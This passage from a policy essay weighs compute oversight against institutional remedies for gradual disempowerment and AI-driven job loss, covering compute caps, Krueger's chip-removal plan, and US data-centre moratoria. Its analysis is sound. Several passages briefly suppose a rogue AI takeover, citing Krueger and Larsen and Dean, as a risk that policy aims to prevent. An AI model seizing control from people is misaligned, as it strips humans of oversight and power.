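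Crowding out seems most likely inside the organisations that already fund AI safety, where the scarce resource is staff time. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post recruiting for Coefficient's AI teams, argues that donors hope to spend tens of billions of dollars but have very few people able to vet projects. By its estimate, a new grantmaker would direct more than $30 million in the first year. Recruiters have reason to stress the shortage, but Coefficient also names staff time as the main limit in its own account of its plans.

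Limited staff time could plausibly hurt structural work by leading grantmakers to favour large grants. Suppose a grantmaker can investigate ten proposals a year, and a $300,000 study of power concentration takes as long to check as a $10 million laboratory. Ten such studies would use only $3 million, so a grantmaker who hopes to give $30 million will favour the laboratories. Fields with few large organisations would then get less money, even if the grantmaker thought them important. Judging by Coefficient's largest grants, however, most of the money would go to alignment and testing groups. Compute policy groups are often small too and could lose out for the same reason.

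Coefficient's call for new organisations, Project Tailwind, automatically filters out proposals unrelated to catastrophic risks from AI. A researcher on gradual disempowerment could apply by presenting it as a catastrophe, as Kulveit and colleagues do. A labour economist who expects a long decline in workers' bargaining power, but nothing worse, would probably have to seek funding elsewhere.

Measuring displacement properly would require sorting each funder's grants by subject, starting before 2023, and government figures on how many officials work on chips, model tests and labour. Coefficient's public database is not enough because it omits some of Coefficient's largest grants, including the $160 million for Resolution. Records of rejected proposals would help most. They would be direct evidence of crowding out if they showed that strong proposals on power concentration kept losing to chip-policy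 proposals when grantmakers ran out of time. If few such proposals ever arrived, the field would be short of people to do the work, and cutting compute policy would not fix that.

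## The argument that compute oversight supports institutional remedies

Compute policy and work on structural risk can compete for grants and staff even if one depends on the other. Defenders of compute oversight can argue that institutional remedies, such as taxes on automation or rules that keep people in charge of important decisions, will be hard to design or enforce while governments don't know who runs AI at scale and have no leverage over them. On this view, oversight provides information, gives institutions time to adapt, and creates a point at which officials can enforce conditions. Each of these benefits also depends on something that compute policy doesn't supply.

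### Information about who runs AI

Even basic facts about AI use are uncertain. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes how Epoch AI estimates the compute that five of the largest developers use for research and for inference (running finished models). Epoch AI has to estimate this because the compute a developer uses can differ greatly from what it owns, and some developers mostly rent capacity from other companies.

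Better figures on AI development and use could help ministries plan. Sastry and colleagues compare forecasts of AI progress to the climate scenarios of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and say that forecasters would need to see what developers are doing. If cloud companies also had to report how much AI computing each industry bought, a labour ministry might notice insurers' use tripling in a year, well before job losses appeared in its annual statistics.

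The ministry would still need payroll records to find out whether the insurers were dismissing clerks or just answering more queries. It would also need a legal right to see the figures, which companies would regard as trade secrets, and authority to act on them. Firms that ran a downloaded model on their own servers might not appear in the figures.

### Time for institutions to adapt

The clearest proposal for giving society more time to adapt is a "compute reserve", one of several ideas that Sastry and colleagues describe without endorsing. A government, or several together, would buy most of the newest AI chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a pace it chose. Every six months or so, it would review how well society was coping. In their example, the reserve decides that AI is advancing somewhat too fast for society to adapt, so it fills half of each order and holds the other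 half for at least another six months. They compare this to a central bank managing the money supply.

How much time a country could gain depends on its rivals. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026 by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted. The group therefore thinks the United States could gain about a year by acting alone, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

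A year is a short time for legislation. The European Commission proposed its rules for AI in hiring in 2021, and they are now due to take effect in December 2027. A year's delay would most help an agency that already had a plan and a budget, for example to extend unemployment insurance to more office workers. It would help much less with the new democratic procedures that Kulveit and colleagues want, because those still need basic research.

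The timing of the year also matters. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a June 2026 essay, argues that time is most valuable in a "critical window" when a danger is close enough to study but hasn't fully arrived. For unemployment, that could be when AI starts to displace workers and voters begin to press for help. A pause years earlier might achieve little, because chips and algorithms would keep improving during the pause and developers could catch up quickly once it ended, a problem known as an overhang.

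An overhang could be especially hard on institutions. A benefits office that can handle 10,000 new claims a month may cope with a steady rise but not with 60,000 claims in one month after a cap expires. Carlsmith (2026) favours giving governments the option to slow AI down, but one of his worries about restraint in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is that built-up progress could harm a society that hasn't adapted to it. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* makes a similar criticism of Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal for a deal between the United States and China. Plan A would pause software progress while the two countries built up huge amounts of compute, and that compute could make progress much faster if the deal collapsed.

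### A place to enforce conditions

Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to evade costly limits on AI's role in the economy. Officials could withhold compute from companies that do. For example, a government might let a company rent more than a certain number of chips only if it paid a tax on its AI revenue and reported how its customers used its models. A company that stopped paying would lose access to the chips.

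Such a condition needs a tax law, inspectors to check compliance, and courts to hear appeals. Across borders, it also needs trust. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that compute-based verification is contested because compute is linked to enforcement, with some countries already restricting exports of key hardware. A government that has lost access to chips through export controls may well refuse to let inspectors count the ones it has, even if the stated purpose is to tax automation.

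Chip inspectors also cannot check whether some remedies are working. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every large investment a company makes. If the company's managers approve whatever their AI system recommends, they comply with the letter of the law, and the company's use of compute would not reveal what they are doing.

### Krueger's case for removing the chips

David Krueger draws a stronger conclusion from this difficulty than most. He is a co-author of the gradual disempowerment paper, a professor at the University of Montreal, and the founder of Evitable, a non-profit that campaigns against the race to build superintelligence. In April 2026 he argued that governments should dismantle the AI chip supply chain by getting rid of both the chips in data centres and the factories that make them. Governments could compensate the companies and pay people to hand over unrecorded chips,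 and they would need ways to check on each other.

In *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila asked Krueger that spring why governments couldn't simply require a human in the loop, for example by forbidding AI systems to control money. Krueger replied that enforcing such a rule would take "unprecedented levels of surveillance", because AI is software that people can run on their own computers. He expects an open version of any new system to appear within about a year. He therefore sees three options. Governments can let people use AI freely, in which case competition will push people to hand it more and more decisions. They can watch what everyone does with a computer, which he considers dangerous and likely to fail. Or they can remove the hardware and use the time to work out the technical and social questions properly.

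Much of this follows from his view of the cause. In *Ten different ways of thinking about gradual disempowerment*, also from April 2026, he places gradual disempowerment and a sudden takeover by rogue AI on the same spectrum. He thinks competition could drive both at once, as companies delegate more to AI systems they don't trust while racing to build more capable ones. Removing the chips would reduce both risks, whereas a tax on AI revenue might slow the handover of decisions to AI without preventing a takeover.

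Krueger's position is good evidence that the paper's silence on chip controls doesn't mean opposition to them. But he is only one of its authors, and his proposal has little in common with the compute thresholds now in law. He left the UK's AI Safety Institute partly because he thought its research and safety testing were inadequate, and he told Mattila that such work provides false assurances. He would probably say much the same of a law that lets a developer train any model as long as it publishes a safety plan.

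His priorities also give critics some support. In a January essay, Krueger (2026) said that the main action needed now is an international ban on developing more powerful AI, and that all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct. On this view, institutional remedies can wait until governments have agreed to a ban. If governments never agree, campaigners who followed his advice will have spent years pursuing a ban when they could have worked on labour law or competition policy.

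### Pacing AI by moving compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's blog in November, makes a more modest proposal that starts with disclosure. Each AI company would log every job that runs on its chips, convert the time used into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose, and publish the share of compute that went to each purpose. An independent auditor would check the figures. Larsen and Dean think almost any plan to slow AI needs something like this, because a company could otherwise break the rules on compute it had hidden.

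The second step is to move compute away from research that makes models more capable. Their example shows one company's disclosure before and after:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Research on capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Monitoring for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities work from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. The example is slightly looser than that cap, since 20% of its compute still contributes to capabilities, counting some training on customers' data. They say a year would most likely be too little to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should use it to set up a more durable regime such as Plan A. The time gained would therefore go first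 to another agreement on AI development, not directly to labour or tax policy.

The disclosures could still help with structural risk. The public would learn how quickly each company's service to customers was growing, which is more closely related to AI's economic effects than the size of a training run is. But the published shares wouldn't show which industries the customers belonged to. An auditor who already had access to the logs could add that breakdown for business customers with little extra work, although the proposal doesn't include it.

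### How slower research could speed up automation

In the example, the share of compute that serves customers grows by a factor of about 2.7, from 19% to 51%. Capabilities research loses 45 percentage points, 32 of which go to serving customers. Larsen and Dean present this as a benefit because the company can keep earning money, but someone worried about gradual disempowerment could see it as a drawback. The argument that follows is an inference from their numbers, not a claim they make.

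Suppose each percentage point of the company's compute can run enough software to replace 1,000 office workers, after allowing for everything else customers do with it. The company could then replace 19,000 workers before the cap and 51,000 after it. The cap also delays better models, so models will be able to do fewer jobs than they could have without it. The number of workers replaced is the smaller of the number of jobs the models can do and the number the company has the capacity to serve.

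| Invented case | Without the cap | With the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity, in jobs | 19,000 | 51,000 |
| Many suitable jobs | 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Workers replaced | **19,000** | **51,000** |
| Few suitable jobs | 15,000 | 10,000 |
| Workers replaced | **15,000** | **10,000** |

If capacity is scarce, the cap speeds up automation even though it holds back the models, but it slows automation as intended if the models' abilities are the limiting factor. The calculation assumes that the company's total compute stays the same and that employers want all the capacity on offer.

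Compute capacity appears to be scarce. In the consultancy article *Understanding the New Economics of AI Compute Markets*, Belt and Thomas (2026) report that Anthropic and OpenAI have moved business customers from flat fees to metered pricing. They expect prices to surge at busy times. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* also describes the industry as short of compute. Extra capacity would probably make AI cheaper for employers. It could also improve the models they already use, since developers can raise a deployed model's performance by giving it more compute for each task (*Inference Scaling and AI Governance Technical Report*).

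However, many organisations are slow to change how they work, so employers might not use all of the new capacity. Over several years, the delay to better models could also matter more than a one-off rise in capacity. The cap is therefore most likely to worsen structural risk in its first year or two, when governments would also be least prepared.

Stronger versions of the policy would move more compute to customers. The AI Futures Project suggests a minimum of 70% for serving customers, with another 25% for safety research that companies must publish, and a temporary minimum of 100% as a simple way to pause. Starting from the same 19%, the 70% minimum would multiply the compute available to customers by about 3.7, and the 100% minimum by about 5.3. The proposal mentions job loss only in a footnote, which lists finding economic solutions to it among several other reasons to slow AI down.

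A second measure could deal with the side effect. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* points out that job losses follow the deployment of AI more closely than research, and recommends separate tools for each. It proposes capping and taxing research compute to reduce catastrophic risk and, if more capable systems turn out to replace more workers, taxing the use of AI at a rate that rises with capability. The revenue would arrive when wage tax revenue might be falling. The essay admits two serious problems. Officials would struggle to rank systems by capability, and if the tax were too high, employers would switch to models they can download and run themselves.

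Regulators could also decide where the freed compute goes. The AI Futures Project proposes letting companies meet their safety minimum by donating compute to non-profits that work on AI safety. A legislature could extend this to universities or public services, or require companies to leave some chips idle. Either would reduce the companies' revenue, so they would probably resist it more than a rule that lets them sell the capacity.

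### The danger of concentrated control

The most serious objection to this line of argument is that control over compute is a form of power. Sastry and colleagues warn that companies may capture the regulator, and that governments have used centralised power to entrench inequality and suppress dissent. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, supports building the ability to restrain AI, yet one of his main worries is that international versions of this tend to concentrate power and centralise development.

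Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution makes people more dependent on the state, and their warning applies to chip controls too. A government that rationed compute and also paid most people's incomes would have leverage over both companies and citizens.

Defenders of chip regulation have responded most fully to the surveillance part of this objection. In *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, published on Astral Codex Ten in July 2026, the blogger Scott Alexander compares Plan A with American rules on addictive medicines such as Xanax, under which factories and pharmacies register with the government and accept inspections, while most other people hardly notice. Plan A would require the same of chip factories, large buyers and data centres. Alexander guesses that this would move the chip industry from about the 50th to the 95th percentile of American industries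 for annoying regulation, and raise chip prices by a few per cent. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that proposes hard caps on AI computation, likewise argues that the chip supply chain is narrow enough to make intrusive surveillance unnecessary.

These replies are fairly convincing about ordinary people's laptops, but they apply less to whoever decides how many chips each company gets. Alexander responds to that concern by comparing Plan A with no intervention, in which case he expects one company, or a company and its government together, to win the race and gain control of much of the economy. Plan A would instead slow progress and make companies publish their research methods. Its designers predict that by 2035 about ten companies, spread over three to six countries, would each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute. The slowdown would also give citizens time to argue for institutions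 such as a universal basic income.

Alexander admits that a less idealistic government could pass only the parts of Plan A that concentrate power. It could ban new open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and drop the duty to publish research. This is a serious weakness because a government has most reason to want the parts that concentrate power.

The AI Futures Project defends simple numerical rules on more practical grounds. If every company must devote 70% of its compute to customers, an official can't easily use the rule to punish one the government dislikes. An official who judges each company's overall risk has much more room for favouritism. Bribery is still possible under a numerical rule, but the group thinks it would be easier to detect.

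A percentage cap on the chips used for capabilities research would preserve larger companies' relative advantage. Under a 15% cap, a company with a million chips could use 150,000 and one with 100,000 could use 15,000, so the larger company would keep its tenfold lead. If every company were instead capped at 50,000 chips and the smaller one still used 15,000, the gap would shrink to about three to one. A fixed cap would therefore spread power more, but it would also help weaker companies catch up with the leaders, which some people worried about catastrophe would rather avoid.

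Krueger's plan would remove the power to ration chips by eliminating the chips. It would still depend on inspectors, and a government that secretly kept its chips would have an enormous advantage over everyone who had given theirs up.

### Guardrails and their limits

Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails for compute governance:

- **Leave out small-scale and non-AI computing.** They estimate that in 2022 AI chips for data centres were less than 1% of high-end chips and about one in 400,000 of all chips.
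- **Protect privacy.** Regulators should collect only what they need, and new technology might let them confirm that a company has complied without seeing anything else.
- **Use compute controls only where action in advance is justified.** Heim and colleagues would likewise keep them mainly for harms too large to compensate.
- **Review the rules often.** Regulators should check at least once a year whether thresholds and lists of controlled chips are still suitable.
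- **Write safeguards into law.** These include limits on what regulators may demand, public consultation, judicial review, protection for whistleblowers, and public reports.

The limit to harms that justify action in advance is most relevant to structural risk. Governments can use insurance or retraining to compensate people who lose their jobs, so ordinary job losses would rarely justify restricting compute beforehand. Gradual disempowerment might justify it, if its theorists are right that people who lose their influence may never regain it. Whether compute controls are a legitimate response to structural risk therefore depends largely on whether the harm is reversible, which people disagree about. The limit applies mainly to controls, so governments could still require disclosure for less severe harms.

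### When the two kinds of work help each other

Compute oversight and institutional remedies fit together best in disclosure. Disclosure gives regulators little power over what companies do, and an official who watches for dangerous research and an economist who studies automation could both use the same audited logs. But the economist would have to help design the disclosure forms. If only safety specialists write them, the forms will probably cover research in detail and treat all customers as one category.

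A cap on research helps institutions if they have plans ready for the extra time, and if another policy limits how fast the freed compute replaces workers. A government could, for example, start the cap and an expanded wage-insurance scheme on the same day. If it imposed the cap alone, the freed compute could move to employers while the labour ministry was still studying the problem, and the two aims would conflict.

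Giving a government direct control over who gets chips is the riskiest way to combine compute oversight with institutional remedies. That control could make taxes and labour rules enforceable against the largest AI companies, but only a government that courts and voters can restrain would reliably use it that way. Where those restraints are weak, work on strengthening them should come before the controls, even if that delays protection against catastrophe.

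## Data-centre moratoria as a compute lever for economic and social ends

Governments can also limit compute through data-centre moratoria, which temporarily halt construction or permits. These moratoria do not target particular models or set FLOP thresholds. In 2026 they became far more common in the United States than frontier-model laws, and their supporters talk mostly about electricity bills, water, jobs and corporate power.

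### How a building halt limits compute

AI chips need buildings with a lot of electricity and cooling, so if construction stops, the number of chips in use can't grow for long. A halt therefore affects the running of finished models as well as training. If computing becomes scarce and expensive, some employers will keep workers such as invoice clerks a little longer. A training threshold can't have that effect, and a cap that moves compute from research to customers could lead employers to replace those workers sooner.

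Governments with no expertise in AI can also impose a halt. A town council that can't test a model for dangerous abilities can still refuse to rezone a field for a data centre. Residents don't need to understand AI to object to noise or higher electricity bills, and someone worried about automation can ask for the same halt as a neighbour worried about the river.

### What the federal bill would stop

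The most ambitious proposal is the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, introduced on 25 March as S. 4214. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, introduced the same text in the House in June as H.R. 9442. Under the bill, nobody could start, continue or upgrade an AI data centre until Congress had passed certain other laws. A site would count as an AI data centre if it met either of these tests:

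- Its operator uses it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase with no definition in the bill.
- Its capacity is above 20 megawatts, and it can either deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid.

The 20-megawatt power test covers sites that could train a frontier model, but it applies equally to sites that only answer customers' queries. If an NVIDIA H100 chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a 20-megawatt site could power about 14,300 of them. If each ran at 40% of its top speed of 10^15 operations a second, a training run using all of them would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 20 days and California's 10^26 in about 200. Newer chips would take less time.

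The bill could also apply to a 25-megawatt, liquid-cooled supercomputer that forecasts the weather. It has no exemption for universities or public computing, so it could block California's planned public cluster, CalCompute, if the cluster were large enough.

The bill also doesn't define "upgrading". If the term includes replacing old chips, the halt would nearly freeze the country's AI hardware. If it doesn't, owners could double their computing power in existing buildings by installing chips that do twice as much work per watt.

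The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on each AI data centre, covering its water and electricity use, emissions, noise, wages and the jobs it created. The reports would not have to include how many chips a site has or which industries buy its computing. They would show how many guards and technicians work there, but not how many office workers its customers had replaced.

The bill would also ban exports of chips, computers and networking equipment for AI data centres, or for other AI work at scale, to any country without laws comparable to those it demands of Congress. Probably no country has such laws. The EU's AI Act, for instance, doesn't share AI companies' wealth with the public. The ban would therefore cover America's allies as well as China. A foreign government that wanted American AI hardware would have to pass worker protections of its own, which today's chip controls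 aren't meant to bring about.

### The conditions for lifting the halt

The halt would end only when Congress had passed one or more laws that met all the conditions below and expressly ended it.

| Condition | Kind of measure |
|---|---|
| The federal government reviews and approves AI products before release | Mainly model safety |
| Policies prevent job displacement due to AI | Institutional remedy |
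| AI companies' wealth is shared with the American people | Institutional remedy |
| Affected communities can approve or reject a data centre | Institutional remedy, for decisions about sites |
| New data centres create union jobs with strong labour standards | Institutional remedy, for people who work on the sites |
| New data centres get no government subsidy | Partly an institutional remedy, since it limits public support for large companies |
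| New data centres don't raise consumers' utility bills | Consumer protection |
| New data centres don't worsen climate change or harm the environment | Environmental protection |

Only the first is about AI products themselves, and it is broader than the state frontier laws. It has no compute threshold, and reviewers would have to make sure that a product doesn't threaten working families, privacy, civil rights or "the future of humanity". So a regulator could object to a small invoice-processing program because of its effect on clerks.

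The bill's opening findings combine the two kinds of concern as well. They list ten warnings or examples involving prominent technologists and executives. By a simple count, six are about machines taking over people's work, and another is Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance that AI will wipe people out. The findings also quote the 2023 open letter on pausing large training runs. In this case, the sponsors used warnings of extinction to support demands about wages and wealth.

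The conditions are weaker as law than they look. No official or court has the job of deciding whether a new law prevents job displacement, so Congress would judge its own work. Since one Congress can't bind the next, a later majority could also lift the halt with a one-sentence law, without meeting any of the conditions. Read strictly, a duty to prevent job displacement is very hard to meet and might keep the halt in place forever, but on a loose reading a modest retraining grant could be enough.

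### Who supports it

The House bill gained supporters slowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) counted nine Democratic co-sponsors in June. By the end of August, LegiScan's tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), listed 15 sponsors including Ocasio-Cortez, all Democrats, or about 3% of the House. An Associated Press report in March, carried as PBS's *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026), had said the bill was unlikely to advance. The House Energy and Commerce Committee, where the bill is pending, prepared to vote on data-centre energy legislation in the summer, but Siegel and Portuondo's *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (2026) reported that a moratorium was not under consideration.

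Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, which improved the bill's prospects somewhat. On 17 November a group of current and incoming House Democrats called for its passage at an event hosted by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group. Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026) lists Jim McGovern and Chellie Pingree among them. McGovern is the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, which controls how bills reach the House floor, and Pingree is in line to chair the subcommittee that funds the Interior Department. Bills that haven't passed lapse when the new Congress begins in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce this one.

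Supporters of a moratorium give different reasons. Sanders spoke of "Big Tech oligarchs" making decisions that would reshape the economy and democracy (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez began her own announcement with government surveillance and sexual deepfakes. Terri Sewell of Alabama stressed workers and her district's water (Office of Rep. Terri Sewell, *Rep. Sewell Cosponsors Legislation to Pause AI Data Center Construction*, 2026).

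Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, separately urged Senate Republicans in November to act on a moratorium before they lost their majority. His earlier bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, the GRID Act, would require data centres to have their own power source so that they don't raise other customers' bills. Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) suggests possible partners in both parties, but most have backed something narrower. Roger Marshall of Kansas supports local moratoria, and Raphael Warnock of Georgia wants one for his state. The economist Matt Hasan told the magazine that a coalition demanding accountability is not the same as one prepared to halt construction nationally.

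### State and local halts

New York has the first statewide moratorium. On 14 July Governor Kathy Hochul ordered the state's environmental agency to stop reviewing incomplete permit applications for data centres that can use 50 megawatts or more, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *New York Enacts First Statewide Moratorium on Data Centers*. Her office said the pause would last up to a year, though Jones Day's *New York Enacts First Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) notes that the order itself has no such limit. Meanwhile, officials are studying data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and climate.

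The state legislature had passed a stricter bill in the last hours of its session. It would lower the threshold to 20 megawatts and add new electricity rates and labour protections for data-centre development. NY Renews, a coalition of nearly 400 environmental justice, labour and community groups, urged Hochul to sign it. The bill had not yet reached her desk in early December, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* (Dalban, 2026).

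Republicans have ordered halts too. In September, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas extended a pause on data-centre approvals to environmental permits. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) describes the extension as one of a series of escalating moves before the election. Two watchdog groups counted 35 permitting actions by Texas regulators in the weeks after the order, according to *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds* (Baddour, 2026). The state's environmental agency said it was complying with the order.

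Most halts are local. By October nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had paused or banned data centres, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). Voters had decided 47 local ballot measures by 4 November, 46 of them in favour of tighter control. Edmond, Oklahoma, has since extended its pause to June 2027, and Boise, Idaho, adopted one although no company had applied to build there.

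*More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that officials in Boise, Memphis and Marshalltown, Iowa, object to data centres over electricity, water, noise and emissions. None of the reasons listed is that AI will replace workers. A quiet data centre with its own clean power supply would meet many of their objections, but the AI running in it could still automate just as many office jobs.

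The local halts have also done little to reduce the supply of compute. The research firm SemiAnalysis checked projects one by one and found about 21 gigawatts of planned capacity in areas with moratoria, but only three projects, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, were likely to be late. Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* compares this with the 38 gigawatts due to open in 2027. Most of the halts did not cover a project's site, did not apply to the permit it needed, or came at the wrong time. The audit left out the Texas pause, which could have a larger effect if regulators enforce it.

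### Objections to a national halt

A national halt would be much harder to avoid and much more expensive. Building crews would have to stop work on half-finished sites immediately, and the bill includes no help for them. The Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Washington Examiner that a moratorium would limit internet capacity and slow critical services. Bolt (2026) reports in *Sanders Admits AI Data Center Ban Could Cause a Recession*, published by the conservative site Townhall, that Sanders has acknowledged that a halt could risk a recession and has blamed the technology companies for ignoring the consequences. A recession would hurt many of the workers the bill is meant to protect, possibly before AI had replaced them.

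Construction could also move abroad. Iceotope's *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* argues that investment relocates when a community refuses it. Iceotope sells cooling systems for data centres, so it has a commercial interest, but the point is plausible, especially for a town whose neighbours still issue permits. The bill's export ban addresses relocation overseas by making foreign sites harder to equip, though companies might find suppliers outside its reach. The ban would also cut American chip firms off from most foreign customers while their home market was shrinking. A stricter ban would therefore reduce relocation but increase the risk of recession.

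A moratorium on new data centres would leave existing ones running, and better software could let their owners do more with them. Suppose today's capacity is enough to automate 100,000 jobs, and each year better software halves the computing needed per job. After two years the same buildings could automate 400,000 jobs. The moratorium would still slow automation, because new construction would have raised that figure further, but it wouldn't protect the first 400,000 workers.

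A moratorium would also help companies that already own data centres, because computing would be scarce. A company with ten large data centres could charge more for its computing, and a start-up with none couldn't build one to compete. Unless Congress taxed the resulting profits or regulated access, the moratorium could strengthen the corporate power that many of its supporters oppose.

### Could the campaign displace more direct measures?

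The federal bill is a good counterexample to the idea that compute policy must concentrate on sudden catastrophes, because its sponsors attached demands about jobs, wealth and local consent to a limit on compute. The bill is evidence that a coalition exists, though a small one in Congress. It does not set out a remedy, since it contains no tax rate, insurance scheme or rule on dismissals, and someone would still have to write those if Congress passed it.

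Time spent on the moratorium could delay work on worker protections. Labour unions and the staff of sympathetic legislators have limited time, and a rally against a data centre is easier to organise than a campaign for wage insurance. The moratorium is less likely to divert environmental groups from this work. Without a moratorium to support, Food & Water Watch would more likely campaign about water than about taxes on AI profits, so its involvement probably adds support for worker protections.

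A compromise could do more damage than the campaign itself. Protecting electricity customers is the easiest of the conditions to turn into a bipartisan law. A bill by Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, would have made technology companies pay for the power infrastructure their data centres need. It stalled in the Senate, though President Trump said he would have signed it. If a similar law passes, many people who joined the campaign over their electricity bills may leave, and the demands about jobs and wealth would lose one of their largest groups of allies.

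There is no sign yet that any legislator has dropped a labour or tax bill to work on the moratorium. The new Congress will provide better evidence, because its Democratic majorities will have to decide which bills get hearings. If the sponsors also introduce separate bills on displaced workers and AI profits, those bills could advance even if the moratorium fails.
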